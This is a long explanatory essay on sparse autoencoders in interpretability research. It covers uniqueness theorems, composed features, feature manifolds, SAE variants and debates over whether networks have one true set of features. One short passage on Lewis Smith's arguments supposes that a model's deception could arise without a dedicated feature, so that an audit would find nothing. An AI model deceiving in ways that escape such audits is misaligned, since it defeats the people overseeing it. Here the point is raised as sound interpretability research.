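No other dictionary that reconstructs the inputs exactly is sparser than the atoms, and one with fewer features needs at least twice as many active features on some input. For example, if 30 active atoms are enough for any input, a dictionary with even one fewer feature needs at least 60 on some input. Both dictionaries must also keep different sparse combinations well apart, which is a stricter form of the spark condition.

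The proof of the last line compares small groups of atoms with the rival features needed to build them. If the rival always uses fewer than 2K features at once, any K atoms together need fewer than 2K rival features. Any group of up to 2K atoms also needs at least as many rival features as it has atoms, because the atoms' directions are independent. Peng and colleagues show that these two facts let every atom be paired with its own rival feature, so the rival cannot be smaller. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems, and provide proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

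The theorem is also relevant to the "French question" feature, which outperformed its two parts in the earlier example. That feature can rebuild an activation with 5 units of "French" and 12 of "question", but not one with 10 and 6, which lies on a different line. It also cannot represent a French statement by itself. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". To mention a tree alone, this person needs another word meaning "no sidewalk", so the invented word saves nothing. The theorem does not cover the coloured shapes in the Apollo Research post, because it requires every combination to occur and no shape there is both blue and red.

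### Which atoms a limited dictionary finds

Real dictionaries are probably too small to hold every atom, and they rebuild activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues cover this case with what they call the recovery principle. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and rank the atoms from the most to the least frequent. For a dictionary of m features, T(m) is the total frequency of the atoms that do not fit:

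```
T(m) = p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + … + p_M
atom i is recovered if  p_i ≥ C · T(m)
```

An atom is "recovered" if some dictionary feature points in almost the same direction and switches on for almost the same inputs. The constant C depends on the accuracy required, but not on m or M. The dictionary's error only has to be within a fixed factor of the minimum.

Suppose that exactly one atom is active on each input and that frequencies follow the power law p_i ≈ 0.61/i². The commonest atom is then active on 61% of inputs, the second on 15% and the third on 7%. The frequencies after the m-th add up to about 0.61/m, so the condition becomes i ≤ √(m/C). With C set to 4 for illustration, the guarantees are these:

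| Width m | Total frequency left out, T(m) | Atoms guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0061% | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000061% | 500 |

In theory, a dictionary 100 times as wide is guaranteed to contain ten times as many atoms, including all those guaranteed for the narrower one. This would explain why dictionaries differ, since a wider one includes atoms further down the list, and one trained on different text has a different list. Peng and colleagues tested both predictions on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into lists of numbers.

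The guarantee is weak, since it covers 5% of the narrowest dictionary in the table and 0.05% of the widest. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations. The guarantee also depends heavily on how fast the atoms' frequencies fall. If they fell only as 1/i, the theorem would guarantee none of the atoms at C = 4, even for a dictionary with room for half of them, because the missing half would still be too common. Shi and colleagues report that token frequencies fall at roughly that rate. Atoms need not be distributed like tokens, but the theorem is of little use unless atom frequencies fall faster.

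### How the theory explains mixed features

Some dictionary features respond to loosely related things, and others split when researchers train a wider dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into several narrower ones for digits, letters and other cases. Peng and colleagues explain both observations with "molecules", learned directions that combine several atoms.

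Suppose three atoms, "pet", "dog" and "cat", are at right angles and always occur at strength 1. In that order, a text about dogs has the activation (1, 1, 0) and a text about cats has (1, 0, 1). If the dictionary has only one feature, the best direction is (2, 1, 1), scaled to length one, which is mostly "pet". If it has two, the best choice is one feature for each kind of text. Each text then needs only one active feature, and there is no longer a general feature for pets. If the strengths vary instead, a dictionary with three features, two of them active at once, can have a separate feature for each atom, including "pet".

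In a dictionary of 4,096 features for one of the embedding models, one feature responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise. Peng and colleagues broke its direction down into features from a dictionary of 131,072, which had separate features for these subjects. But they used the larger dictionary's features as stand-ins for atoms, and a still larger dictionary might divide those features again, so the example illustrates the theory without confirming it.

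Features that always come with another one cause a further difficulty. If "dog" never occurs without "pet", then one can rewrite the sum:

```
1·pet + 1·dog  =  1.5·pet + 1·(dog − 0.5·pet)
```

Both versions use two features and give the same activation, so the direction for "dog" is not unique. Each feature switches on for the same inputs in both versions, and Peng and colleagues' theorem for hierarchies guarantees only that a dictionary gets these inputs right. A researcher who steers a model by adding the "dog" direction could get different effects from two dictionaries that are equally correct by this standard.

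Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a less hopeful conclusion about hierarchies, proving that no feature in an optimal dictionary is active only when another is, so "dog" and "pet" cannot both be separate features. The two results concern different training rules. Dorrell studied a penalty on total activity, which is smaller for a combined feature, such as "French question", than for its two parts. Peng and colleagues assume a cap on the number of active features, so a second feature adds no penalty if the cap allows it. The atomic theory's claim about hierarchies therefore applies to SAEs with a cap, such as the TopK type, and not to the original ReLU type.

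Dorrell's analysis supports the atomic view for sparse features that occur independently. Each feature in a pair takes its full range of strengths while the other is off, so merging them slightly would not lower the training loss, whatever the angle between their directions.

### What the theorems assume

Theorem 1 and the recovery principle together rest on five main premises.

| Premise | What it requires | Can researchers check it on a real network? |
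|---|---|---|
| Exact sparse sums | Every activation is a sum of at most K atoms, with nothing left over | Partly: they can measure what a dictionary leaves over, but a badly trained one also leaves something |
| Rich combinations | Every set of K atoms occurs, at widely varying strengths | No, because they don't know the atoms |
| Atoms that appear apart | For any two atoms, a minimum share of the inputs with one lack the other | Only for learned features |
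| The right L0 | The dictionary allows as many active features as there are active atoms | Only indirectly |
| Distinct directions | Different sparse combinations give clearly different activations | Only for learned features, on combinations that occur in the data |

No finite collection of texts strictly satisfies the premise about rich combinations. Each text supplies one point, and a finite number of points always fits on a finite number of lines, which the definition of richness rules out when K is 2 or more. Language also excludes some combinations, since no word begins with both "a" and "b". These problems are less damaging because Hillar and Sommer's theorem needs only a finite sample and Garfinkle and Hillar's can work with few combinations. But Theorem 1, which also covers rivals of other sizes, assumes the strong version of the premise.

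The premise about L0 matters more in practice. Peng and colleagues found in simulations that recovery depends on a suitable L0, with some room for error. They also suggest that a sparsity penalty set too high explains the clusters of similar features in Anthropic's dictionaries, such as the San Francisco landmarks around a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. That may be right, but without an independent way to set the width and the L0, anyone who finds mixed features can blame those settings rather than the theory. Peng and colleagues mention a proposal to choose the L0 at which the learned directions overlap least. This could work if the atoms overlap little, but again nobody can check that directly.

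### Making sparse autoencoders identifiable

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) aim for identifiability, a more modest goal than recovering the true features. They call an SAE identifiable if two training runs give nearly the same directions and nearly the same feature strengths on each input, apart from order and sign. If two runs disagree, at least one has failed to find the true features, though both could still be wrong if they agree.

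Two SAEs could learn the same directions and still report different features for the same text. Suppose both dictionaries contain four directions in one plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The activation (3, 3) is the sum of 3 units of each of the first two, or of √5 units of each of the last two. Both descriptions are exact and use two features, so one SAE could report the first pair and the other SAE the second.

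Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the standard TopK SAE. They allowed negative strengths, added a penalty that pushes features active together towards right angles, and replaced the encoder with one that refines its answer over five steps. They also proved that two SAEs must nearly agree if their errors are low, the directions of features active on pairs of inputs are distinct enough, and the combinations of active features and their strengths vary enough. When they later translated the proof into Lean, they found that their condition on varied strengths was too weak and tightened it.

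They then trained pairs of SAEs on artificial activations built from 4,096 known directions, and on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The table shows how much the sets of active features overlapped between runs, where 1 means complete agreement.

| Version | Artificial activations | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 |
| With negative strengths | 0.487 | 0.631 |
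| With the right-angle penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.526 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.375 |

The full method almost solves the problem on artificial data, which is built to satisfy the sparse-sum equation. On Pythia, it reconstructs the activations best of the four methods, but the dictionaries it learns match one another least. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck before it reaches the best solution, and say the SAEs may also be too small. The results would also make sense if Pythia's activations are not exact sparse sums, so that several dictionaries fit them about equally well. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

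### Why uniqueness does not establish the premise

A uniqueness theorem shows that if activations are sparse sums of atoms, only one set of atoms fits. But a training run produces a dictionary whether or not activations have this structure. Average-linkage clustering likewise gave a single tree for the four species, on the false assumption that they had all changed at the same rate. Peng and colleagues say that Theorem 1 does not prove that atoms exist. They also note that the hypothesis might be false, since it implies a unique answer and SAEs trained with different random seeds disagree. They reply to this objection with the recovery principle, which allows imperfect dictionaries to differ.

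Even an exact sparse fit would not show that a dictionary has recovered the model's own features, because a dictionary with a separate feature for every activation rebuilds any finite dataset perfectly, using one feature at a time. Garfinkle and Hillar limit the size of the dictionary for this reason. The hypothesis is informative only if a much smaller dictionary also gives a sparse fit on new inputs.

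Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, give a reason to expect the premise to hold. They consider a network that learns to predict labels whose probabilities are determined by weighted sums of some underlying quantities. They prove that if the network has enough dimensions and reaches the lowest possible loss, the part of its activation that the output uses is a linear function of those quantities. If the quantities are also sparse and meet the spark condition, dictionary learning can recover them. With too few dimensions, the best activation is generally a non-linear function of the quantities. When eight dimensions were relevant, small trained networks with a flexible encoder beat those with a linear one if they had fewer than eight dimensions, but the advantage disappeared at eight.

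This argument supports linearity, but part of the linearity comes from assuming that the labels depend on weighted sums. The argument applies most directly to the final activation, which feeds the output, while researchers often train SAEs on middle layers. A language model that chooses among many thousands of tokens may also have more relevant quantities than dimensions, in which case the same theory predicts distortion.

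Even if activations are sums of atoms, the atoms need not be model variables. In the earlier example, the later computation depends only on p² + q². The pattern of sparse activity could single out p and q as the only correct dictionary, even though the other pair gives the same total and no later layer would distinguish between the two pairs.

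## The view that dictionaries describe the data and the method

A dictionary can fit a layer's activations exactly and still miss what later layers use. The Apollo Research post of January 2025 argued that this will usually happen. It distinguished features of the activations, which help explain the statistics of a layer's activity, from features of the model, which the network's own computations use. In one precise version of this distinction, features of the activations give the shortest description of the activity in bits, while features of the model give the simplest causal diagram of the whole network, with a node for each feature and as few arrows as possible. A standard SAE is trained on one layer's activations without information about later layers, so its training can only reward a good description of those activations. The post supports its claim with four cases.

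### A pattern that the network ignores

Suppose the network that treats x and y as independent computes x + y, and its training data always lie on the curve y = x². Given x = 2 and y = 7, a pair that never occurred in training, it still returns 9, so the curve plays no part in the computation. But a dictionary trained on the network's activations could easily have a feature that is active only when x is between 1 and 2, because short stretches of the curve describe the data efficiently.

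The post concludes that fully explaining a network's activations may be harder than explaining the model, because activations contain so many regularities that the network never uses. One objection is that training a language model to predict text rewards it for learning any regularity that helps, so it has probably learned many of the patterns in its activations. This is plausible for common patterns but less convincing for rare ones, which hardly affect the training loss, and a wide dictionary can include a great many rare patterns.

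### Curves cut into pieces

In another case, the activations lie on a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE might approximate the curve with 500 features, each covering a short segment, while the network uses 100 directions, spaced more closely where later layers need precision. Both codes are sparse, but few of their features would match, and the activations don't show where the network needs precision.

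*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows such segments forming. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features, given points on a circle, divided it into arcs, with each feature active on part of it. It is easy to calculate why extra features help. If one of n evenly spaced features is active at a time, the share of the squared length that it fails to rebuild is on average

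```
1/2 − sin(2π/n) / (4π/n)

n = 4:  18%        n = 8:  5%        n = 24:  0.6%
```

Each increase in width lowers the error, even though the circle has only two dimensions. An SAE may therefore use many features on a common curve and leave out rarer features.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The model's activations for days of the week, colours, temperatures and years lie on smooth curves or surfaces. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly. They then trained five types of SAE on the same layer. The dictionaries rebuilt the curves from overlapping pieces and needed many more features than the curves had dimensions.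 Most dictionaries represented years with some features that switched on every ten years, following the last digit, and others that tracked the decade. The TopK type separated days of the week by angle, while the ReLU type used straight boundaries.

The steering results suggest that the network uses the curves, so they are probably not artefacts. Where a dictionary cuts them depends partly on the SAE, but this need not matter if researchers can put the pieces back together. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by how strongly they tended to occur together or exclude each other. This recovered the structures for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed one they had not known about, for the degree of uncertainty in scientific text. They still call this a workaround, because features with mixed meanings make the groups unreliable.

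### The coloured shapes

The case of the coloured shapes shows most clearly how sparsity can select the wrong features. Let b, r, s and c be perpendicular directions of length one for blue, red, square and circle. The network's activations are

```
blue square = b + s        red square = r + s
blue circle = b + c        red circle = r + c
```

Two dictionaries of the same width rebuild all four exactly:

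| | Separate features | Composed features |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | blue, red, square, circle | blue square, red square, blue circle, red circle |
| Active features per input (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Total activity per input | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The composed features have a lower sparsity penalty whether the SAE penalises the number of active features or their total strength. They match the network's own categories if later layers respond to each of the four objects in its own way, but not if those layers read colour and shape separately. The activations are identical in both cases, so training an SAE on them cannot show which case holds.

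Even an SAE that had to use separate colour and shape features could not determine their directions, because adding any vector v to both colours and subtracting it from both shapes leaves every activation unchanged: (b + v) + (s − v) = b + s.

If the separate features are the atoms, the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues would rule out the sparser composed dictionary, but the theorem assumes rich combinations of features, which this data lacks. Blue never occurs with red, and the four pairs that do occur always have strengths of 1 and 1, so each pair supplies only one point instead of the varied strengths the theorem requires.

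If features vary in strength, so that blue can be pale or vivid and shapes can be faint or sharp, the blue squares fill part of one plane and the blue circles fill part of another. By Hillar and Sommer's argument about planes that meet in a line, any exact dictionary of four features with two active per input must contain "blue", even if some pairs are missing from the data. But this argument relies on limiting the number of active features, and a penalty on total activity can still favour composed features.

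Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested SAEs with this penalty on a toy network that stored two pairs of alternatives, like two colours and two shapes, each as opposite directions along one axis. The SAEs mostly learned diagonal directions that mixed the two pairs, even more cleanly when the features' strengths varied independently. If strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average penalty works out to 1 for the separate features and 0.94 for the diagonal ones, although both dictionaries use two features per input.

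Readers of the post objected that the SAEs had not failed, because the experimenters had chosen the "true" features themselves and the activations contained no trace of that choice. Anders agreed about the data with equal strengths, where the diagonals were the natural description. The objection doesn't really support the SAE as a way to find the model's features, since the Apollo Research post also says that the activations lack the necessary information.

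In a further test, three quarters of the inputs had only one active feature. By the same calculation, the separate features have the lower penalty in this test, 0.63 against 0.77. More of the SAEs found them, but some still did not, so at least some of the failures came from imperfect training and not from the sparsity rule.

A different training rule can discourage composed features. *MetaSAEs* (2026) adds a penalty on features that decompose into others. The resulting features were active together less often and had higher auto-interpretation scores, though the reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. But a rule that always favours separate features would be wrong for a network that uses composed ones. The Apollo Research post calls it cheating to build in the product of colour and shape, because researchers would have to know in advance how later layers use the activations.

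### When sparsity favours separate features

SAEs do not always learn composed features. Suppose there are two groups of nine features, such as nine colours and nine textures, and k features from each group are active at once. A dictionary of separate features needs 18 entries, with 2k active. A dictionary of pairs needs 81 entries, with k² active if each pair is active whenever both its parts are.

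| k | Separate features active (2k) | Composed features active (k²) | Lower L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Composed |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | Separate |

The coloured shapes have k = 1. The Apollo Research team itself gave the k = 3 example to correct the impression that SAEs find only composed features. They expected a well-tuned SAE to learn the 18 separate features.

The original ReLU type of SAE penalizes total activity. With perpendicular directions and every part at strength 1, the six separate features have a total activity of 6. The nine pairs can rebuild the same activation with a strength of √2/3 each, for a total of 4.24. At k = 3, this type of SAE could therefore learn the pairs rather than the separate features if it had room for 81 pairs. The outcome depends on the type and width of the dictionary as well as on the data.

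A lower L0 would not show what the network uses either. Later layers might use the 81 pairs because those are more convenient for some computation. Apollo claims that an SAE trained on one layer cannot show whether they do, whichever dictionary is sparser.

Defenders of dictionaries can answer that the difference matters little, since the effect of "red" on later layers is just the combined effects of "red square" and "red circle". The Apollo team replied that the same defence would work for raw neurons, which lose no information. People wanted a dictionary so that they would not have to piece the features together from the network's later computation. This objection seems right for anyone trying to reverse-engineer a network, but the composed feature is good enough for someone who only wants to know whether an activation carries information about red squares.

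### By-products of a calculation

The remaining case extends the example of ten neurons that together approximate x². In that small network, the output weights show which of the ten dimensions matters. The post's larger version has a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, using ten neurons for each, so the average neuron takes part in 20. Each function has its own ten-dimensional region, and perhaps only one direction in that region affects later layers. There are too many regions to keep separate, so they overlap. An SAE could find many directions that are active when a function is in use. The examples that activate these directions would look sensible, but the directions would be unlikely to match the ones that affect later layers.

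Zhou and Klindt's theorem allows for such by-products because it guarantees a linear code only for the part of the activation that the output depends on. The remaining dimensions do not affect the training loss and "may be nonlinear or arbitrary".

The usual reply is that by-product features still switch on for the right inputs. Someone monitoring a network could use such a feature to tell when the network is computing x², but changing the feature might not affect the result.

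The four cases show how a dictionary could go wrong, but not how often it does. The Apollo team accepted that they had no conclusive argument, and said they put "may be" in their title for that reason. They claimed only that a good decomposition very likely needs some information about how the network uses its activations, not that activations are useless.

### The shapes that each type of SAE can find

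An SAE's rules limit what it can find, whatever the network uses. The encoder first computes a reading for each feature, then changes the readings to fit a rule. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes this second step as a projection, which replaces the list of readings with the nearest list in an allowed set. A ReLU SAE allows any list without negative numbers. A TopK SAE also requires that at most k numbers differ from zero. The readings (3, −1, 2) become (3, 0, 2) in a ReLU SAE and (3, 0, 0) in a TopK SAE with k = 1. JumpReLU combines the ReLU rule with a projection onto lists of zeros and ones, which determines whether each feature is on or off.

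These sets determine the regions where a feature can be active. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. If activations for "cold", "warm" and "hot" lie in that order on a line, a feature can be active for "cold" alone or "hot" alone, but not for "warm" alone. A TopK feature is active where its reading is among the k highest, which gives it a wedge-shaped region. Without offsets, doubling an activation doubles all the readings and leaves their order unchanged, so the same TopK features are active for "warm" and "hot" if the two differ only in strength. TopK also allows as many active features for a concept with one dimension as for a concept with a hundred.

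Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They scored features with F1, which is 1 when a feature is active for every point in a cluster and for no others. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU features reached 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never exceeded about 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK did poorly on both. They also tested clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other types adjusted how many features they used.

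They also built a new type, SpaDE, which measures the distance from an activation to a set of learned points and lets the number of active features vary. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the plane. They then turned to a small language model trained on an artificial grammar and to the vision model DINOv2, using pictures from ten classes. SpaDE's best features again matched the categories most closely, and some matched perfectly, such as those for French horns and gas pumps.

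The experiments are good evidence that the types are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that SpaDE finds the network's own features. Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE around the two properties that the artificial tests varied, and they considered only concepts that exclude each other. In the real networks, they scored features against parts of speech and image classes, which are human categories. SpaDE itself assumes that distance separates concepts, and they warn that it can learn features that are too specialised.

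### The fat giraffe

A thought experiment about a network that draws animals on request suggests that sparsity may be the wrong thing to look for. The network's first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty layers draw the animal from these numbers alone. The later layers do not need the category "giraffe". If someone set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, these layers would draw one, even if the training data had contained no unicorns.

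An SAE trained on these later layers would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because one active feature is sparser than fifty. A wider SAE might add "fat giraffe". These labels would accurately describe the requests, but not how the network draws. Good summary variables like size and furriness apply to every animal and can take almost any combination of values, so they are about as dense as variables can be.

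The best reply is that a language model does many different things, but only a few at a time. Furriness is irrelevant in a Latin sentence or a computer program. The fifty variables could be dense when the model describes animals and still be sparse across all text. A dictionary of limited width also has to cover every other subject, so it may do better with fifty features for animals than with a thousand for individual species. This makes sparse dictionaries more reasonable for language models than for the drawing network. But the argument relies on a shortage of features, and a dictionary with enough of them could go back to one per species.

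### What an optimal dictionary does with unsuitable data

Dorrell worked out that an SAE with unlimited width has an optimal dictionary with one feature for each ray of data, where a ray is a straight line of activations starting from the SAE's constant offset. This is because a penalty on total activity favours a single combined feature over its parts. If no two activations lie on the same ray, the dictionary can have one feature per activation, except for activations close enough to the offset to need none. In this limit, the features split until they list the data, regardless of what the network computes.

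The same analysis covers a single quantity that varies along a line. If the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, the optimal dictionary represents it with one feature. Otherwise the dictionary uses two features that point in opposite directions, one for values above the median and one for values below it. A pair of opposite features can therefore come from a single variable, because a standard SAE cannot give a feature a negative strength.

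Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, had already found such pairs among dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens. According to Dorrell, the pairs disappeared in an SAE that allowed negative strengths, so the split into two comes from the method, though the underlying direction does not seem to. When Sun and colleagues removed the space that these features span and trained new SAEs, far fewer dense features emerged. An SAE that produced dense features regardless of the activations should have produced them again. The same feature can thus reflect both a real direction in the activations and a division that the SAE imposed.

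Dorrell also tested whether an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, meets the conditions for an optimal dictionary. These include the condition that no feature is active only when another is. On text like that used in training, none of about 14 million feature pairs broke the conditions, but some did on code and on French and German Wikipedia. One feature that responded to islands and beaches in ordinary web text responded to nested indentation in code.

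A researcher who finds no hierarchies in a dictionary cannot conclude that the network has none, because the training rule would have removed them. But sparse features that occur independently would also pass Dorrell's test, so a dictionary that passes it may still contain the network's own features.

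## The view that no single set of features is the right one

The two views so far both assume that a network has one correct set of features, and they disagree about whether an SAE can find it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call this the assumption of the "One True Decomposition" and argue that the field adopted it without examining it. Biologists explain living things through organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as one step in a larger process, or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Likewise, when a wider dictionary splits a feature for base64 text into narrower ones, neither dictionary has to be wrong. Williams and colleagues would judge each by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and which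 one is better may depend on the purpose.

### From memorised cases to the steps of an algorithm

Part of the disagreement arises because people use the word "feature" to mean different things. In a February 2026 Alignment Forum post, alignment researcher Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC) argued that these meanings lie on a spectrum. At one end, a feature stands for a single memorised input. Further along, it stands for a group of inputs that the network handles alike, and at the far end it is a true step in the network's algorithm.

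Chan's example resembles the coloured shapes. A network looks at twenty pictures of blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes, and has to name the kind of object. Suppose that one layer represents colour and shape, and the next layer combines them into an answer. There are at least three ways to describe the first of these layers:

| Features | Number | Counterpart in software |
|---|---|---|
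| Colour and shape | 2 | The program's own variables |
| Kinds of object | 4 | Groups of inputs that should behave alike |
| Individual pictures | 20 | A separate check of every input |

All of them can be accurate for these twenty pictures, although only colour and shape are the layer's own variables. Chan thinks that widening an SAE could well move it down the table. The network also represents minor details, such as a furry surface, that two features would miss but more could capture.

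In early 2024 Chan argued, much like the critic with the fat giraffe, that features of this kind would be useless. Chan retracts this in the later post. If a network's internal activity differs between the four kinds of object but is similar within each kind, someone testing whether it can be fooled can study four cases instead of every possible picture. Where a network has memorised facts, such as celebrities' birth dates, features for single facts may be the right description of what it does. Chan still concedes that an account built on features other than the network's own will probably generalise differently from the network.

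### Three explanations of one small layer

One reason not to insist on the true steps is that they are hard to find even in a tiny network. Chan's evidence is a network that learned modular addition, which works like a clock: eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. The network represents each number as an angle. Chan and colleagues first concluded that its middle layer multiplies sines and cosines, because

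```
cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b
```

On a clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. The formula for the cosine of their sum gives (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0, which is the cosine at both 3 o'clock and 9 o'clock. A similar formula for the sine gives 1, which leaves only 3 o'clock. The researchers checked their account by running every possible input. But they had not explained how the layer could multiply when its neurons only add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero.

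Chan later guessed that the layer used an old trick for multiplying with squares:

```
x · y = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4        for 3 and 5:  16 − 1 = 15
```

Neurons of this type can approximate a square by joining short straight lines, so the guess was reasonable. It was also wrong. In later work, Chan and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve. In simplified form, with θ = (a + b)/2 and φ running once round the circle,

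```
∫ ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) · cos 2φ dφ  =  ⅔ · cos 2θ  =  ⅔ · cos(a + b)
```

Each neuron covers one angle φ. It adds cos(a − φ) and cos(b − φ), which gives cos(θ − φ) times a scale that depends on the gap between a and b. The factor cos 2φ is a fixed output weight. Summing the neurons is then like adding thin rectangles under the curve, and no neuron has to multiply one input by another.

This history supports pluralists less than it may seem to. The squares and the integral are rival accounts of how the same neurons work, and the integral was accepted because it fits them. The formula with sines and cosines remains valid because it describes what the layer as a whole computes without specifying how the neurons do it. So descriptions at different levels of detail can all be correct, but an explanation at any one level can still be wrong. Chan adds that the only steps anyone can definitively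 call "true" come from toy networks trained on tasks like this.

### The strong feature hypothesis

In August 2024, Lewis Smith, then on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, made a broader case for doubting what he called the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that all of a network's computation works on directions that each have a single meaning people can understand. Smith accepted that networks represent some of their variables as directions. If the full hypothesis were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model, and an auditor could check that every entry was safe. Smith suspected that few researchers would defend the hypothesis outright but thought many research plans depended on it.

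Smith's first doubt was about which concepts are simple. "Dog" might be one concept or a combination of breeds, and "greyhound" might be simpler than "dog". A wide dictionary can always add narrower entries, which Smith compared to Funes, a Borges character who gives every number its own name and can't see why that defeats the purpose of a number system.

He also pointed out that a program can have variables that match nothing in its input or output, such as a count of how many times a loop has run. A network might have such variables too, and a researcher who judges features by the text that activates them would probably dismiss them as meaningless. Even an obvious label leaves much unexplained. An "Arabic" feature might respond only to the letters or also to the grammar, and these would require very different mechanisms.

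One of Smith's arguments comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something without storing it as a separate item. A chess program may choose one move over another because it searched many positions ahead and the first move led to better results on average. Some variable has to record the choice, but there may be no variable that represents the reason for it. Bacteria likewise behave as though they were trying to maximise their descendants, without representing that goal internally. If a model's deceptive behaviour arose this way, an auditor could search for a deception feature and find nothing, because the model would not need one.

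Explaining a network's abilities entirely by its features also leads to a regress. Suppose a network gets a knight's moves right by using a feature for the rule. Something in the network then has to apply that feature correctly, and if this takes another feature, the explanation never ends. So some parts of the network must work correctly without using a further feature.

In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He now thinks the regress refutes any version of the hypothesis in which each feature has a single understandable meaning. He finds it more defensible to say that networks compute with a set of directions whose meanings may be obscure, though he doubts this too. The claim is close to the atomic theory of Peng and colleagues.

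The regress is a good reason not to stop at labeling a feature. It is still compatible with the view that a network passes information between layers along a definite set of directions, provided researchers also explain what the later layers do with them. The chess program shows that a system can know something without having a matching variable, but not that this is common in language models. Smith himself said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model.

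Some philosophers of the field still think there is a single right explanation of a network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network which generalises contains its own explanation of what it does, made up of computations on learned representations, and that this explanation is unique. An explanation is faithful if the activations it predicts at each layer match the network's, so getting the right outputs by another route does not count. This test would rule out many accounts, including the one with squares if it predicted the wrong neuron activity. But both dictionaries for the coloured shapes rebuild every activation exactly, so the test doesn't distinguish them. Matching activations would therefore not be enough to identify the network's own explanation, even if it is unique.

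### Several kinds of species

Philosophers of biology have developed this kind of pluralism in more detail. The best-known definition of a species is a group of populations that interbreed with each other but not with outsiders. It works well for birds, but bacteria reproduce without mating, and nobody can observe which fossil animals mated. Biologists use other definitions for these, based on descent, ecological role or genetic similarity, and the definitions don't always pick out the same groups. Philip Kitcher argued in the 1980s that no single definition is correct for all of biology, because some questions are about shared structure and others about shared history.

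John Dupré extended the argument to everyday classifications. Botanists at the time commonly put onions and garlic in the lily family. Florists and cooks had no reason to follow them, and Dupré held that the florists' and cooks' categories were just as real as the botanists'. He called his position promiscuous realism. The pheneticists, by contrast, had hoped that overall similarity would give one classification for general use.

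A pluralist can still say that some groupings are wrong. European doctors were long puzzled that malaria was missing from places where the mosquito thought to carry it was common. That mosquito turned out to be several species that looked almost identical as adults but did not normally interbreed and differed in how readily they spread the disease. Grouping them together is harmless in a guide to the insects' appearance but a mistake in a plan to control malaria.

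The same test works for a network. Pluralism is true of the layer whose later computation depends only on p² + q², since other pairs of features predict every result as well as p and q do. But a description that records only p + q is wrong, because it gives 7 both for p = 3, q = 4 and for p = 5, q = 2, while the later computation gives 25 for the first and 29 for the second.

Species pluralism is persuasive mainly because interbreeding, descent and ecology are separate processes, and biologists can say which process each definition of a species is based on. Someone who calls two dictionaries equally good should likewise be able to say what each one predicts and where it would fail, because otherwise people could use pluralism to defend any dictionary.

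### Finding concepts without trusting the features

Some uses of dictionaries don't require the features to be real. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, distinguish between tasks that start with a known concept and tasks meant to find one. SAEs had done badly on the first kind. In 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers using SAE features did no better than those using the model's activations directly. In another evaluation, with 500 concepts, asking a language model to include a concept in its answer worked better than steering with an SAE. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority after results like these.

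The classification results are not very surprising, since an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activation. But a classifier for basketball players doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to look for. Suppose a researcher wants to know why some headlines get more clicks. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a method that trains an SAE on numerical summaries of the headlines, picks the features that best predict clicks, and has a language model put each one into words. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting, and people rated them more helpful.

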